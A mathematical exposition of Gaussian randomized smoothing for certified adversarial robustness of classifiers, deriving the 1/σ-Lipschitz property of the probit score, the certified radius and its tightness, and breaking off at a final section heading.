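# The Lipschitz interpretation of Gaussian-smoothed classifiers

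## What is a Gaussian-smoothed classifier, and what does a Lipschitz bound certify?

A Gaussian-smoothed classifier is built from another classifier. To label an input, it adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common label. This method, called randomized smoothing, is meant to protect against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model give the wrong label. Many defences against such changes failed once someone designed a better attack. Smoothing belongs to a smaller group called certified defences, which come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction.

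A short way to reach that proof is to show that the smoothed classifier's scores cannot change quickly as the input moves. A function's Lipschitz constant measures how quickly it can change, and a separate line of research uses Lipschitz constants to certify neural networks without adding noise.

### Averaging over noise

Let the input x be a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. A hard classifier returns one label for x, while a soft classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. Most neural networks are soft until the last step, which picks the class with the largest score. The course notes *Lecture 14* (2019) point out that either kind can be converted into the other. We can make a hard classifier soft by giving its chosen class a score of 1 and the rest 0, and we can make a soft classifier hard by keeping only its top class, which discards the scores. Either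 kind can serve as the base classifier, the model that smoothing starts from.

Now fix one class, and let h(x) be the base classifier's output for it. The smoothed probability of that class is

p(x) = E[h(x + σZ)],

where Z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and E is the average over all draws of Z. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on every coordinate. If the base classifier is hard, h takes only the values 0 and 1, and p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x receives this label. Analysts know the passage from h to p as the Weierstrass transform. Each class has its own h and its own p. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest p; p_A stands for that largest value and p_B for the runner-up's.

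Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a certified defence called PixelDP. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first guarantee that cannot be improved without knowing more about the base classifier. Their theorem holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or design, but the smoothed classifier works well only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour picture from a standard benchmark with ten classes) has 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the noise vector has a length of about 28, compared with around 1 for the perturbations in question. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

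Nobody can compute p(x) exactly when the base classifier is a large network, so in practice one estimates it from samples. Sampling takes computing time and leaves some uncertainty about the true value. This report treats p_A and p_B as known until it discusses estimation.

### From a jump to a slope

The effect of smoothing is easiest to see in one dimension. Let h(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0 and h(x) = 0 for x < 0. A nudge across zero flips the output from 0 to 1, however small the nudge. With noise, x + σZ is at least 0 when Z ≥ −x/σ, and because the bell curve is symmetric this has the same probability as Z ≤ x/σ. Hence

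p(x) = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function (CDF): Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most z. The jump has become a slope. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed probability climbs from 0.02 at x = −1 to 0.16 at x = −0.5, reaches 0.50 at zero, and goes on through 0.84 at x = 0.5 to 0.98 at x = 1. Doubling σ stretches the same climb over twice the distance.

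The slope of the smoothed step at x is φ(x/σ)/σ, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the standard Gaussian density. Since φ peaks at φ(0) = 0.399, the smoothed step is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides. When σ = 0.5, the slope at zero is about 0.80.

The inverse CDF, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the z at which Φ(z) equals that probability. For example, 90% of a standard Gaussian lies below about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Statisticians call Φ⁻¹ the probit function, so G(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the probit score of a class, which is its smoothed probability p(x) expressed in Gaussian standard deviations.

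| Probability p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Density φ at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.33 | 0.027 |
| 0.06 | −1.55 | 0.119 |
| 0.10 | −1.28 | 0.175 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.399 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.175 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.027 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.003 |

NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* lists the area between 0 and z, so checking such values against it requires adding 0.5 to each entry. The probit scale is symmetric about one half and stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about three quarters of a standard deviation, while the much larger change in probability from 0.5 to 0.6 takes only about a quarter. As p approaches 1, the probit score grows without limit.

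The smoothed step Φ(x/σ) is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its probit score is Φ⁻¹(Φ(x/σ)) = x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ.

Smoothing doesn't change any labels in this example, because p(x) exceeds one half exactly when x is positive. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for any two-class linear classifier, one that returns the sign of w·x + b. Its smoothed probability for the positive class is Φ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖)), which is the smoothed step function along the direction w. Smoothing does change labels where the base classifier is irregular. Suppose it returns class A everywhere on the line except in a sliver between −0.05 and 0.05. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x = 0 lands in the sliver with probability 0.08, so the smoothed classifier returns A there too, with p_A = 0.92, and an attacker can no longer change the label by moving an input into the sliver.

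### What a Lipschitz constant certifies

Distances in what follows are ℓ2 distances, the ordinary straight-line kind: the square root of the sum of squared differences. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. The step function has no such constant, since its output changes by 1 over a distance as short as one likes. The smoothed step has one, 0.399/σ. Every hard classifier that returns more than one label fails in the way the step function does. So when people speak of a Lipschitz classifier they mean that the scores behind the label are Lipschitz, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, spell out.

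Two more terms turn this into a guarantee. The margin at x, M(x), is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. A certified radius at x is a distance within which someone has proved that the prediction stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, connected the two for neural networks: if the whole vector of scores F(x) is L-Lipschitz, then no perturbation shorter than

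M(x) / (√2·L)

can change the prediction.

To prove this, suppose that moving the input by δ lowers the top class's score by a and raises a rival's score by b. These two score changes are coordinates of the change in F, which has length at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The sum a + b is therefore at most √2·L‖δ‖, which it reaches when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2. Every rival starts at least M(x) behind the top class, so none can draw level while √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than M(x). With L = 1 and a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.71.

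The √2 comes from bounding the score vector as a whole. If we know only that each score is individually L-Lipschitz, the top score can fall by as much as L‖δ‖ while a rival rises by the same amount. The radius then shrinks to M(x)/(2L), the version *Lecture 14* proves. Smoothing gives this weaker, per-score bound, so its radius will also contain a factor of 2.

Such a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong at x can have a large certified radius, and is then provably wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of test images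 correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Their classifier with σ = 1 labelled only 44% correctly but still had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3. An attacker limited to a radius of 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

### Why a large margin proves nothing by itself

Computing the margin takes only one run of the network, but the Lipschitz constant L is harder to obtain. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 also multiplies the margin and L by 1,000, but leaves every label and the certified radius unchanged. We therefore can't judge robustness from the margin without knowing L.

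Brau and colleagues give an example in which the network with the larger margin is less robust around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinarily trained ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Assuming L = 1 would have given a certified radius of 7.2, about a hundred times too large. By the same formula, this network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A second network, designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, had a certified radius of 0.24 around the image. That radius corresponds to a margin of roughly 0.34, a thirtieth of the first network's, but it is more than three times the distance within which the first network's margin fell to zero.

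Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that computing L for an existing network is NP-hard for common architectures, so in practice it can't be found exactly for large networks. An upper bound is enough for a certificate, because overestimating L only makes the radius smaller than it could be, while underestimating it would make the certificate false. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound and takes little computation, but the result is usually very loose.

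Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L was. For a small convolutional network trained in the usual way, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, about an eightieth of the median perturbation of 0.97 that a standard attack needed to fool the same network. They then trained with a loss function that lowers the correct class's score by √2·c·L, where c is the desired certified radius. This pushes the network to score the correct class higher than the others by a margin that is large relative to L. The median certified radius rose to 1.02. Most later work on Lipschitz networks goes further and constrains the layers themselves.

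### The result that joins the two ideas

Smoothing gets its Lipschitz constant from somewhere else. It leaves the base network as it is, with whatever enormous or infinite constant that network may have, and the noise supplies the bound:

*For any base classifier output h with values between 0 and 1, the probit score G(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance.*

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this for σ = 1 in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and the general case follows by rescaling the input. The constant L depends only on σ, so it is known before looking at the base classifier. This avoids the problem that made margins meaningless. No smaller constant works for all base classifiers, because the step function's probit score is a line of slope exactly 1/σ.

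From here on, we use one numerical example, with σ = 0.5 and an input at which the top class has p_A = 0.9, the runner-up has p_B = 0.06, and other classes share the remaining 0.04. Of 1,000 noisy copies of this input, about 900 typically receive the first label and 60 the second. The table above gives the probit scores, 1.28 and −1.55. Since 1/σ = 2, neither score can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 can therefore push the top class's score no lower than 1.08 and the runner-up's no higher than −1.35. These limits correspond to probabilities of 0.86 and 0.09, so the prediction is safe at that distance by a wide margin.

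## Why is the inverse Gaussian CDF of a smoothed probability 1/σ-Lipschitz?

How fast the probit score G(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes depends on how fast p changes with the input and how much Φ⁻¹ amplifies that change. The amplification depends only on the value of p and is greatest near 0 and 1. We therefore need the steepest slope that a smoothed probability can have at each value of p. This maximum slope decreases as the amplification increases, and the two effects cancel.

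The proof below is Salman and colleagues' proof of their Lemma 2, with the noise level σ written out and a few steps filled in. As before, h is the base classifier's output for one class and Z is the standard Gaussian noise. The vector u has length 1, and the slope of p along u is the rate at which p changes as x moves in the direction of u.

### Stein's formula

Write t = x + σZ for a noisy copy of the input. The smoothed probability is then an integral over all possible copies,

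p(x) = ∫ h(t)·γ(t − x) dt,

where γ(v) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2)·e^(−‖v‖²/(2σ²)) is the density of the noise. The input x appears only inside γ. Moving x slides a Gaussian across a fixed function h, so we can differentiate the Gaussian and leave h alone. As x moves along u, the density γ(t − x) changes at the rate γ(t − x)·((t − x)·u)/σ². Since t − x = σZ, one factor of σ cancels, and

slope of p along u = E[h(x + σZ)(Z·u)] / σ.

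This is Stein's formula, named after the statistician Charles Stein. We can take the derivative inside the integral, even though h may be discontinuous, because h never exceeds 1 and each derivative of γ is a polynomial times γ, which decays fast enough for the integral to converge. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the same fact to show that p has derivatives of every order, even when h has none.

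For a smooth h, the slope of p is the average slope of h over the noisy copies. This fails for the one-dimensional step function, whose slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The average slope is therefore 0, but at σ = 0.5 the smoothed step has slope 0.80 at x = 0. Stein's formula gives the correct slope. E[h(σZ)·Z] is the integral of zφ(z) over positive z, which is 0.399, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.80.

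Z·u averages to zero, so the expectation E[h(x + σZ)(Z·u)] in the formula is the covariance between the base classifier's output and the noise component along u. The slope is steep if noise that pushes the input along u also tends to make the classifier predict the class, and zero if the output and that component are uncorrelated.

The formula needs only the values of h, so it is useful outside this proof. Yu (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing*, derives it to minimise functions when one can compute their values but not their gradients. Salman and colleagues tried using it to attack smoothed classifiers without differentiating the base network. The attack was weak in practice, and they suspect that the estimated gradient varies too much between batches of noise.

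### The base classifier with the steepest slope

Fix the input x and the direction u, and let g(z) = h(x + σz) be the base classifier's output as a function of the noise draw z. We know only that g lies between 0 and 1 and that E[g(Z)] = p. We want to find how large E[g(Z)(Z·u)] can be under these two constraints.

We want to choose g(z), between 0 and 1 for each noise draw z, to maximize the average of g(z)(z·u) while keeping the average of g(z) equal to p. The best choice is to set g(z) to 1 for the draws with the largest z·u and to 0 for the rest. Whatever the direction u, Z·u is a standard Gaussian variable, so it is at least c with probability 1 − Φ(c). This probability equals p when the cut-off is c = −Φ⁻¹(p). Let k(z) be 1 when z·u ≥ c and 0 otherwise. In the input space, k describes a base classifier that returns the class only on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space.

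To see that no g does better than k, compare the two. They have the same average, so whatever g is missing inside the half-space must equal what it has placed outside. Move the outside amount in to fill the gap. Every bit of it travels from a draw with z·u below c to a draw with z·u at or above c, so the expectation can only rise, and when nothing is left to move, g has turned into k. The same argument fits in one line of algebra. For every z,

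(k(z) − g(z))·(z·u − c) ≥ 0,

because neither factor is negative inside the half-space and neither is positive outside it. Averaging over Z gives

E[k(Z)(Z·u)] − E[g(Z)(Z·u)] ≥ c·(E[k(Z)] − E[g(Z)]) = c·(p − p) = 0.

In the running example, p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, and many base classifiers fit those numbers. A soft classifier could score 0.9 everywhere, which makes p flat. A hard classifier could return the class unless Z·u lies in the highest 5% or the lowest 5% of its distribution, and the slope at x is again zero because the two tails balance. If it instead returns the class except when Z·u is between −1.28 and −0.84, a band that also has probability 0.1, the expectation is 0.104 and the slope is 0.21. This classifier returns the class when Z·u is below −1.28, where Z·u averages −1.75, but not in the band, where Z·u averages −1.04. Returning the class in the band instead of the tail adds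 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 to the expectation. The resulting classifier is the half-space with cut-off −1.28, which has an expectation of 0.175 and a slope of 0.35.

Salman and colleagues present the exchange argument as a proof by contradiction. They suppose that some function other than the half-space is the best, then move its mass to construct a better one. But working out the new function's value on each region shows that it is the half-space. The proof therefore needs neither the contradiction nor its unstated assumption that a best function exists. *Lecture 14* gives the direct version.

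### The cancellation

What the half-space achieves is easy to calculate. Only the single Gaussian number s = Z·u matters, so

E[k(Z)(Z·u)] = ∫ s·φ(s) ds, taken from c to infinity.

The density satisfies φ′(s) = −s·φ(s), so the integral is φ(c). And since φ is symmetric and c = −Φ⁻¹(p), this equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Putting it into Stein's formula, the slope of p along u is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The bound is the same for every direction, including the one in which p rises fastest, so it also limits the length of the gradient:

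‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) / σ.

For Φ⁻¹, recall that the slope of an inverse function is one over the slope of the original. Φ has slope φ(z) at z, so Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule,

‖∇G(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) ≤ 1/σ.

The table gives both slopes for σ = 0.5, where 1/σ = 2.

| Smoothed probability p | Steepest possible slope of p | Slope of Φ⁻¹ at p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
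| 0.06 | 0.238 | 8.40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 2.51 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.351 | 5.70 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 37.5 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 297 | 2 |

In the running example, the top class's probability of 0.9 can't fall faster than 0.351 per unit of distance, and the runner-up's 0.06 can't rise faster than 0.238. A class with probability 0.99 is far more stable, and its probability can't fall faster than 0.053 in any direction. This is because the base classifier must return that class on nearly all noisy copies, and the remaining copies have too little total probability to produce a steep slope, wherever they lie.

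A bound on the gradient at every point gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole function. Along the straight line from x to x′, G changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so its total change is at most ‖x − x′‖/σ, which proves the lemma.

The exchange argument also shows when the bound is reached. If g differs from k on a set of draws with positive probability, the inequality is strict, and G has a slope below 1/σ along u. So if a probit score has slope 1/σ at even one input, it must come from a half-space, apart from differences on a set of zero volume, and it then has slope 1/σ at every input.

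### Other noise levels, and some wrong constants

The rescaling that carries the lemma from σ = 1 to other noise levels consists of measuring the input in units of the noise, as Delattre and colleagues do. Let h̃(z) = h(σz), and smooth h̃ with noise of standard deviation 1. The result is

p̃(z) = E[h(σz + σZ)] = p(σz),

so p(x) = p̃(x/σ). By the lemma for σ = 1, the probit score of p̃ changes by at most the distance between its inputs. The inputs x/σ and x′/σ are ‖x − x′‖/σ apart, which gives the constant 1/σ. At σ = 0.5, for instance, two images that are 0.1 apart are 0.2 noise units apart, and their probit scores differ by at most 0.2.

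*Lecture 14* scales the wrong way, using h(z/σ) instead of h(σz), and concludes that the probit score is σ-Lipschitz. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) repeats both the scaling and the constant. At σ = 0.5 this constant would be 0.5, but the step function's probit score has slope 2. Using a Lipschitz constant four times too small would make the certified radius four times too large. For σ above 1, the constant is too large and the radius would be too small. The radius that *Lecture 14* states depends on σ correctly, but it doesn't follow from the lemma as printed.

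Salman and colleagues make a smaller error in their closing remark. To cover general σ, they redefine Φ(a) as the integral of e^(−(s/σ)²/2)/√(2π) up to a. Substituting s = σt shows that this equals σ·Φ(a/σ) in the usual notation, which approaches σ instead of 1 as a grows, so it is not a CDF unless σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, for example, it never exceeds 0.5, and the inverse at p = 0.9 doesn't exist. Dividing by σ gives the correct function, Φ(a/σ), whose inverse is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz exactly when Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz. Their proof for σ = 1 doesn't depend on the remark.

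### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

The chain rule requires G to be finite, but Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity and Φ⁻¹(1) is plus infinity. Suppose p(x) = 1 at some input x. Since h never exceeds 1, its average can equal 1 only if h equals 1 on almost every noisy copy of x. A Gaussian gives positive probability to every region with positive volume, however far from x, so h must equal 1 except perhaps on a set of zero volume, an observation Cohen and colleagues also make about their own theorem. Therefore, p is 1 at every input. The same reasoning applies to 0.

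For each class, p is therefore 0 everywhere, 1 everywhere, or strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere. In the last case, G is finite at every input, including every point on the path from x to x′, so the proof holds as written. In the other two cases, p is constant, so an attacker cannot change it and no proof is needed.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) avoids the difficulty by stating the lemma for functions with values strictly between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this would exclude every hard classifier, whose output for a class is always 0 or 1. The restriction is unnecessary because only the average p must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and it does unless h is constant almost everywhere.

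### What the proof does not assume

The argument does not require h to be continuous. h can jump at every boundary between classes, and the regions where it equals 1 can be arbitrarily irregular. The only condition, as Brau and colleagues state it, is that h be measurable, which ensures that its average over the noise exists. Any neural network in use meets this technical requirement. The architecture does not matter either, so the base classifier could be a decision tree or a lookup table instead of a network. It could also be random, as Cohen and colleagues allow in their theorem, in which case h(x) is the probability that it returns the class at x.

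The bound also doesn't depend on the number of coordinates d, even though the noise vector gets longer as d grows. The slope along u involves only the component of the noise along u, which has standard deviation σ whether the input has one coordinate or the 150,528 of a standard ImageNet image. The rest of the noise is perpendicular to the attacker's move. It can affect the value of p, but once p is given, it doesn't affect the bound.

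The lemma applies to each output separately. It doesn't require the class scores to sum to 1, so it also holds for unrelated outputs.

The proof relies on the noise being Gaussian with the same σ at every input, and on h staying between 0 and 1. It also requires h to be defined on the whole input space, a condition Yu notes for Gaussian smoothing in general. For images, the base classifier must therefore return an output even for noisy copies with pixel values darker than black or brighter than white. In practice, a network can do this without modification because it accepts any numbers as input.

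### Who proved it

Two groups published the result within a short time of each other in 2019. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) worked on certifying saliency maps rather than labels. A saliency map assigns each pixel a number for how much it matters to a classifier's decision, and they wanted to guarantee that an attacker could not reshuffle the most important pixels. Because these numbers don't have to sum to 1 as class probabilities do, they needed a theorem that holds for any function with values between 0 and 1.

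Their proof uses no derivatives. They first replace the value h(x) by a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability h(x) and on 0 otherwise, which leaves every average unchanged and turns a soft output into a hard, random one. Then they apply a lemma from Cohen and colleagues, a relative of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. According to this lemma, among all such functions with a given average around x, a half-space has the lowest average around x + δ. Working out that lowest value gives

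p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives G(x + δ) ≥ G(x) − ‖δ‖/σ. Swapping x and x + δ gives the matching upper bound, and together the two bounds show that G is 1/σ-Lipschitz. Levine and colleagues compare the two endpoints directly, whereas Salman and colleagues find the worst slope at each point and add up the slopes along a line.

Within the literature on certified robustness, the lemma is best described as an independent discovery by two groups, both of whom started from the theorem on the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues published in February 2019. Levine and colleagues first posted their saliency paper that May, and Salman and colleagues posted theirs in June. The October version of the saliency paper states the constant 1/σ as a separate lemma, and Levine and colleagues note in a footnote that Salman and colleagues had independently published a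 different proof. Cohen and colleagues added a footnote to their own paper crediting both groups with a more general result, which implies their theorem when applied to each class. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) also credits both groups, while Brau and colleagues cite only Salman and colleagues.

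## How does the certified radius follow, and why can it not be larger?

Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the class that the smoothed classifier returns also has the largest probit score. To change the label, an attacker must move the input until another class's probit score matches the top class's. The lemma limits how fast each score can change as the input moves.

### Two scores that approach each other

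Write G_A and G_B for the probit scores of the top class and the runner-up, and suppose the attacker adds δ to the input x. By the lemma,

G_A(x + δ) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ,

G_B(x + δ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

The scores start Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) apart, and the attacker can close this gap by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. The top class therefore stays ahead whenever ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues proved this radius, and Salman and colleagues derived it from the lemma in this way. The radius holds even if the class that overtakes the top class is not the runner-up at x, because every other class starts no higher than the runner-up and its score is subject to the same Lipschitz bound. A tie is possible at a distance of exactly R, so the inequality is strict.

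In the running example, with σ = 0.5, the probit scores are 1.28 and −1.55, so the gap is 2.84 and R = 0.709. Applying Φ to the two limits gives the worst-case probabilities at each distance.

| Distance moved | Top class, at least | Runner-up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.752 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.290 |
| 0.641 | 0.500 | 0.392 |
| 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.518 |

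After a shift of 0.3, for example, the top class still has a probability of at least 0.752 and the runner-up at most 0.170. The two bounds meet at R, where each is 0.446 and the other classes share the remaining 0.109.

### The one-class form

Often we know only p_A. The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and by the symmetry of the bell curve Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A). Putting this largest possible p_B into the formula gives a radius that needs only one probability:

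σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can also be derived from G_A alone. A class with more than half of the probability wins, however the other classes divide the rest, and a probability of one half corresponds to a probit score of 0. G_A starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it can't reach 0 before the input has moved σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No factor of 2 appears because only one score is involved.

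The one-class radius in the running example is 0.641, about 10% less than R. For perturbations of size between 0.641 and 0.709, the top class may no longer have a majority, but it is still the most probable class. The gap between the two radii is larger when noise scatters the predictions over many classes. If p_A were 0.45, p_B were 0.2, and the other classes totaled 0.35, the two-class formula would certify a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, while the one-class formula would certify nothing.

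*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives both formulas and notes that using the runner-up's probability makes the radius larger. Most practitioners don't estimate that probability. Cohen and colleagues' certification algorithm sets p_B to 1 − p_A so that it has to estimate only one probability from samples. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) observes that many earlier papers state their guarantee with both probabilities but use the one-class form in their code.

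### Why the factor is 2 and not √2

Since each probit score is 1/σ-Lipschitz, the difference G_A − G_B is 2/σ-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues obtain R by dividing the margin between the probit scores by this constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues' rule for Lipschitz networks divides by √2·L instead. Putting L = 1/σ into their rule would wrongly raise the radius in the running example from 0.709 to 1.00.

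That radius would be false, because the rule requires a bound on the whole vector of scores and the lemma bounds each score separately. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so G_B = −G_A. When the top class's score falls, the rival's rises by the same amount, so the vector (G_A, G_B) moves √2 times as far as either score, and its Lipschitz constant can be as large as √2/σ. Substituting this constant into the rule gives √2·√2/σ = 2/σ, so both routes give the same radius.

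With more than two classes, a particular base classifier may allow a larger radius. If the directions in which G_A falls fastest and G_B rises fastest were perpendicular at every input, their difference could change by at most √2/σ per unit of distance. But p_A and p_B do not determine these directions, and for any number of classes there are base classifiers for which the two directions coincide, so a radius computed only from p_A and p_B cannot assume that they are perpendicular.

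### A classifier that changes its label just beyond R

Cohen and colleagues construct such a base classifier to prove that R is tight. Pick any direction u, and describe each point by how far it lies from x along u. The base classifier returns

- class A at points up to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) along u,
- class B at points from −σΦ⁻¹(p_B) onwards,
- other classes in the slab between the two boundaries.

In the running example, the boundaries lie at 0.641 and 0.777. Noise along u has standard deviation 0.5, so a noisy copy of x has the required probabilities of falling on A's side (0.9), on B's side (0.06), and in the slab (0.04).

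As the input moves along u, away from A's half-space and toward B's, G_A falls and G_B rises, both linearly at rate 1/σ. They are equal when the input is halfway between the two boundaries, because a Gaussian centred there gives both half-spaces the same probability. The boundaries are at 0.641 and 0.777, so the midpoint is 0.709, which is R. Beyond R, B is more probable than A, so the smoothed classifier no longer returns A. The table above lists this classifier's actual probabilities for A and B at every distance, including 0.8, where B is more probable.

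The construction requires that the half-spaces do not overlap, which holds when p_A + p_B ≤ 1. True probabilities always satisfy this, so the condition matters only when we replace them with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, as Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows. If the bounds were 0.9 and 0.15, we could lower the second to 0.1 and get a larger radius, so nobody has a reason to use a pair that violates the condition.

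We can also divide the slab among the other classes so that each has any probability we choose at x, provided the total is right. The classifier then matches the original one in every class's smoothed probability at x, but it still changes its label just beyond R. Knowing all the probabilities at x therefore gives no larger certified radius than knowing the largest two.

### What "tight" means

For every perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier that has the given p_A and p_B at x but whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. The largest region that can be certified from σ, p_A and p_B alone is therefore the ball of radius R, which cannot be extended even in a single direction.

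The base classifier in this statement may depend on δ. The one built above is vulnerable only to moves towards B's side. Moving the input the opposite way makes A more probable, and moving it at right angles to u doesn't change the probabilities. Tightness therefore doesn't imply that a given network has an adversarial perturbation just beyond R. The nearest one may be much further away, and someone with more information about the network can sometimes certify a larger radius.

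Two earlier guarantees for the same smoothed classifier were not tight. Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy, the study of how much a noisy computation reveals about its input, and Li and colleagues used tools from information theory. In Cohen and colleagues' plots, R is much larger than Lecuyer and colleagues' radius and moderately larger than Li and colleagues'. All three groups used the same noise and probabilities, so the improvement comes entirely from the proof.

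Smoothing does not change the labels of a two-class linear classifier, and R is exact at every input. Let D = |w·x + b|/‖w‖ be the distance from x to the decision boundary. Then p_A = Φ(D/σ), so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = D, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary at any noise level. For a boundary 0.641 away, σ = 0.5 gives p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1 gives p_A = 0.74, and both give a radius of 0.641. Doubling σ halves Φ⁻¹(p_A), so their product stays the same. More noise enlarges the radius only if the base classifier's p_A falls more slowly than it does in this linear case.

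### The original proof

In their own proof, which doesn't use slopes, Cohen and colleagues fix the shift δ. Among all base classifiers that return A with probability p_A at x, they look for the one least likely to return A at x + δ.

Noisy copies of x and noisy copies of x + δ come from two Gaussians of the same width with different centres. The worst base classifier returns A at points that are common among copies of x and rare among copies of x + δ, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains it. How common a point t is under one Gaussian relative to the other is their likelihood ratio. With γ for the density of the noise, as before, it is

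γ(t − x − δ)/γ(t − x) = e^((t − x)·δ/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The point t enters only through (t − x)·δ, which measures how far t lies in the direction of the shift. The points where the ratio stays below some threshold therefore form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. For the half-space to have probability p_A around x, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. From x + δ it is ‖δ‖ closer, so A's probability there is

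Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Another class's probability at x + δ is highest when its region is a half-space extending in the direction of δ, which gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top class's lowest possible probability at x + δ exceeds this exactly when ‖δ‖ < R.

Thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the worst case by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 as a result about statistical tests. Suppose a statistician sees one noisy point and must decide whether it came from around x or from around x + δ. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of points from around x that the statistician wrongly classifies as shifted. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the statistician detects the most real shifts by classifying a point as shifted when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. A base classifier becomes such a test if we read label B as "shifted". Its false-alarm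 rate is then p_B, and its detection rate is B's probability at x + δ. With σ = 0.5 and a 6% false-alarm rate, no test can detect a shift of 0.3 more than 17% of the time, which is the 0.170 in the table.

The proof of the lemma follows the same pattern as the exchange argument. Let k be 1 on the half-space and 0 elsewhere, let τ be the threshold that defines it, and let h be any other output with the same average around x. For every t,

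(h(t) − k(t))·(γ(t − x − δ) − τ·γ(t − x)) ≥ 0,

and integrating over t shows that no h has a lower average around x + δ than the half-space.

### Is the Lipschitz proof really free of Neyman–Pearson?

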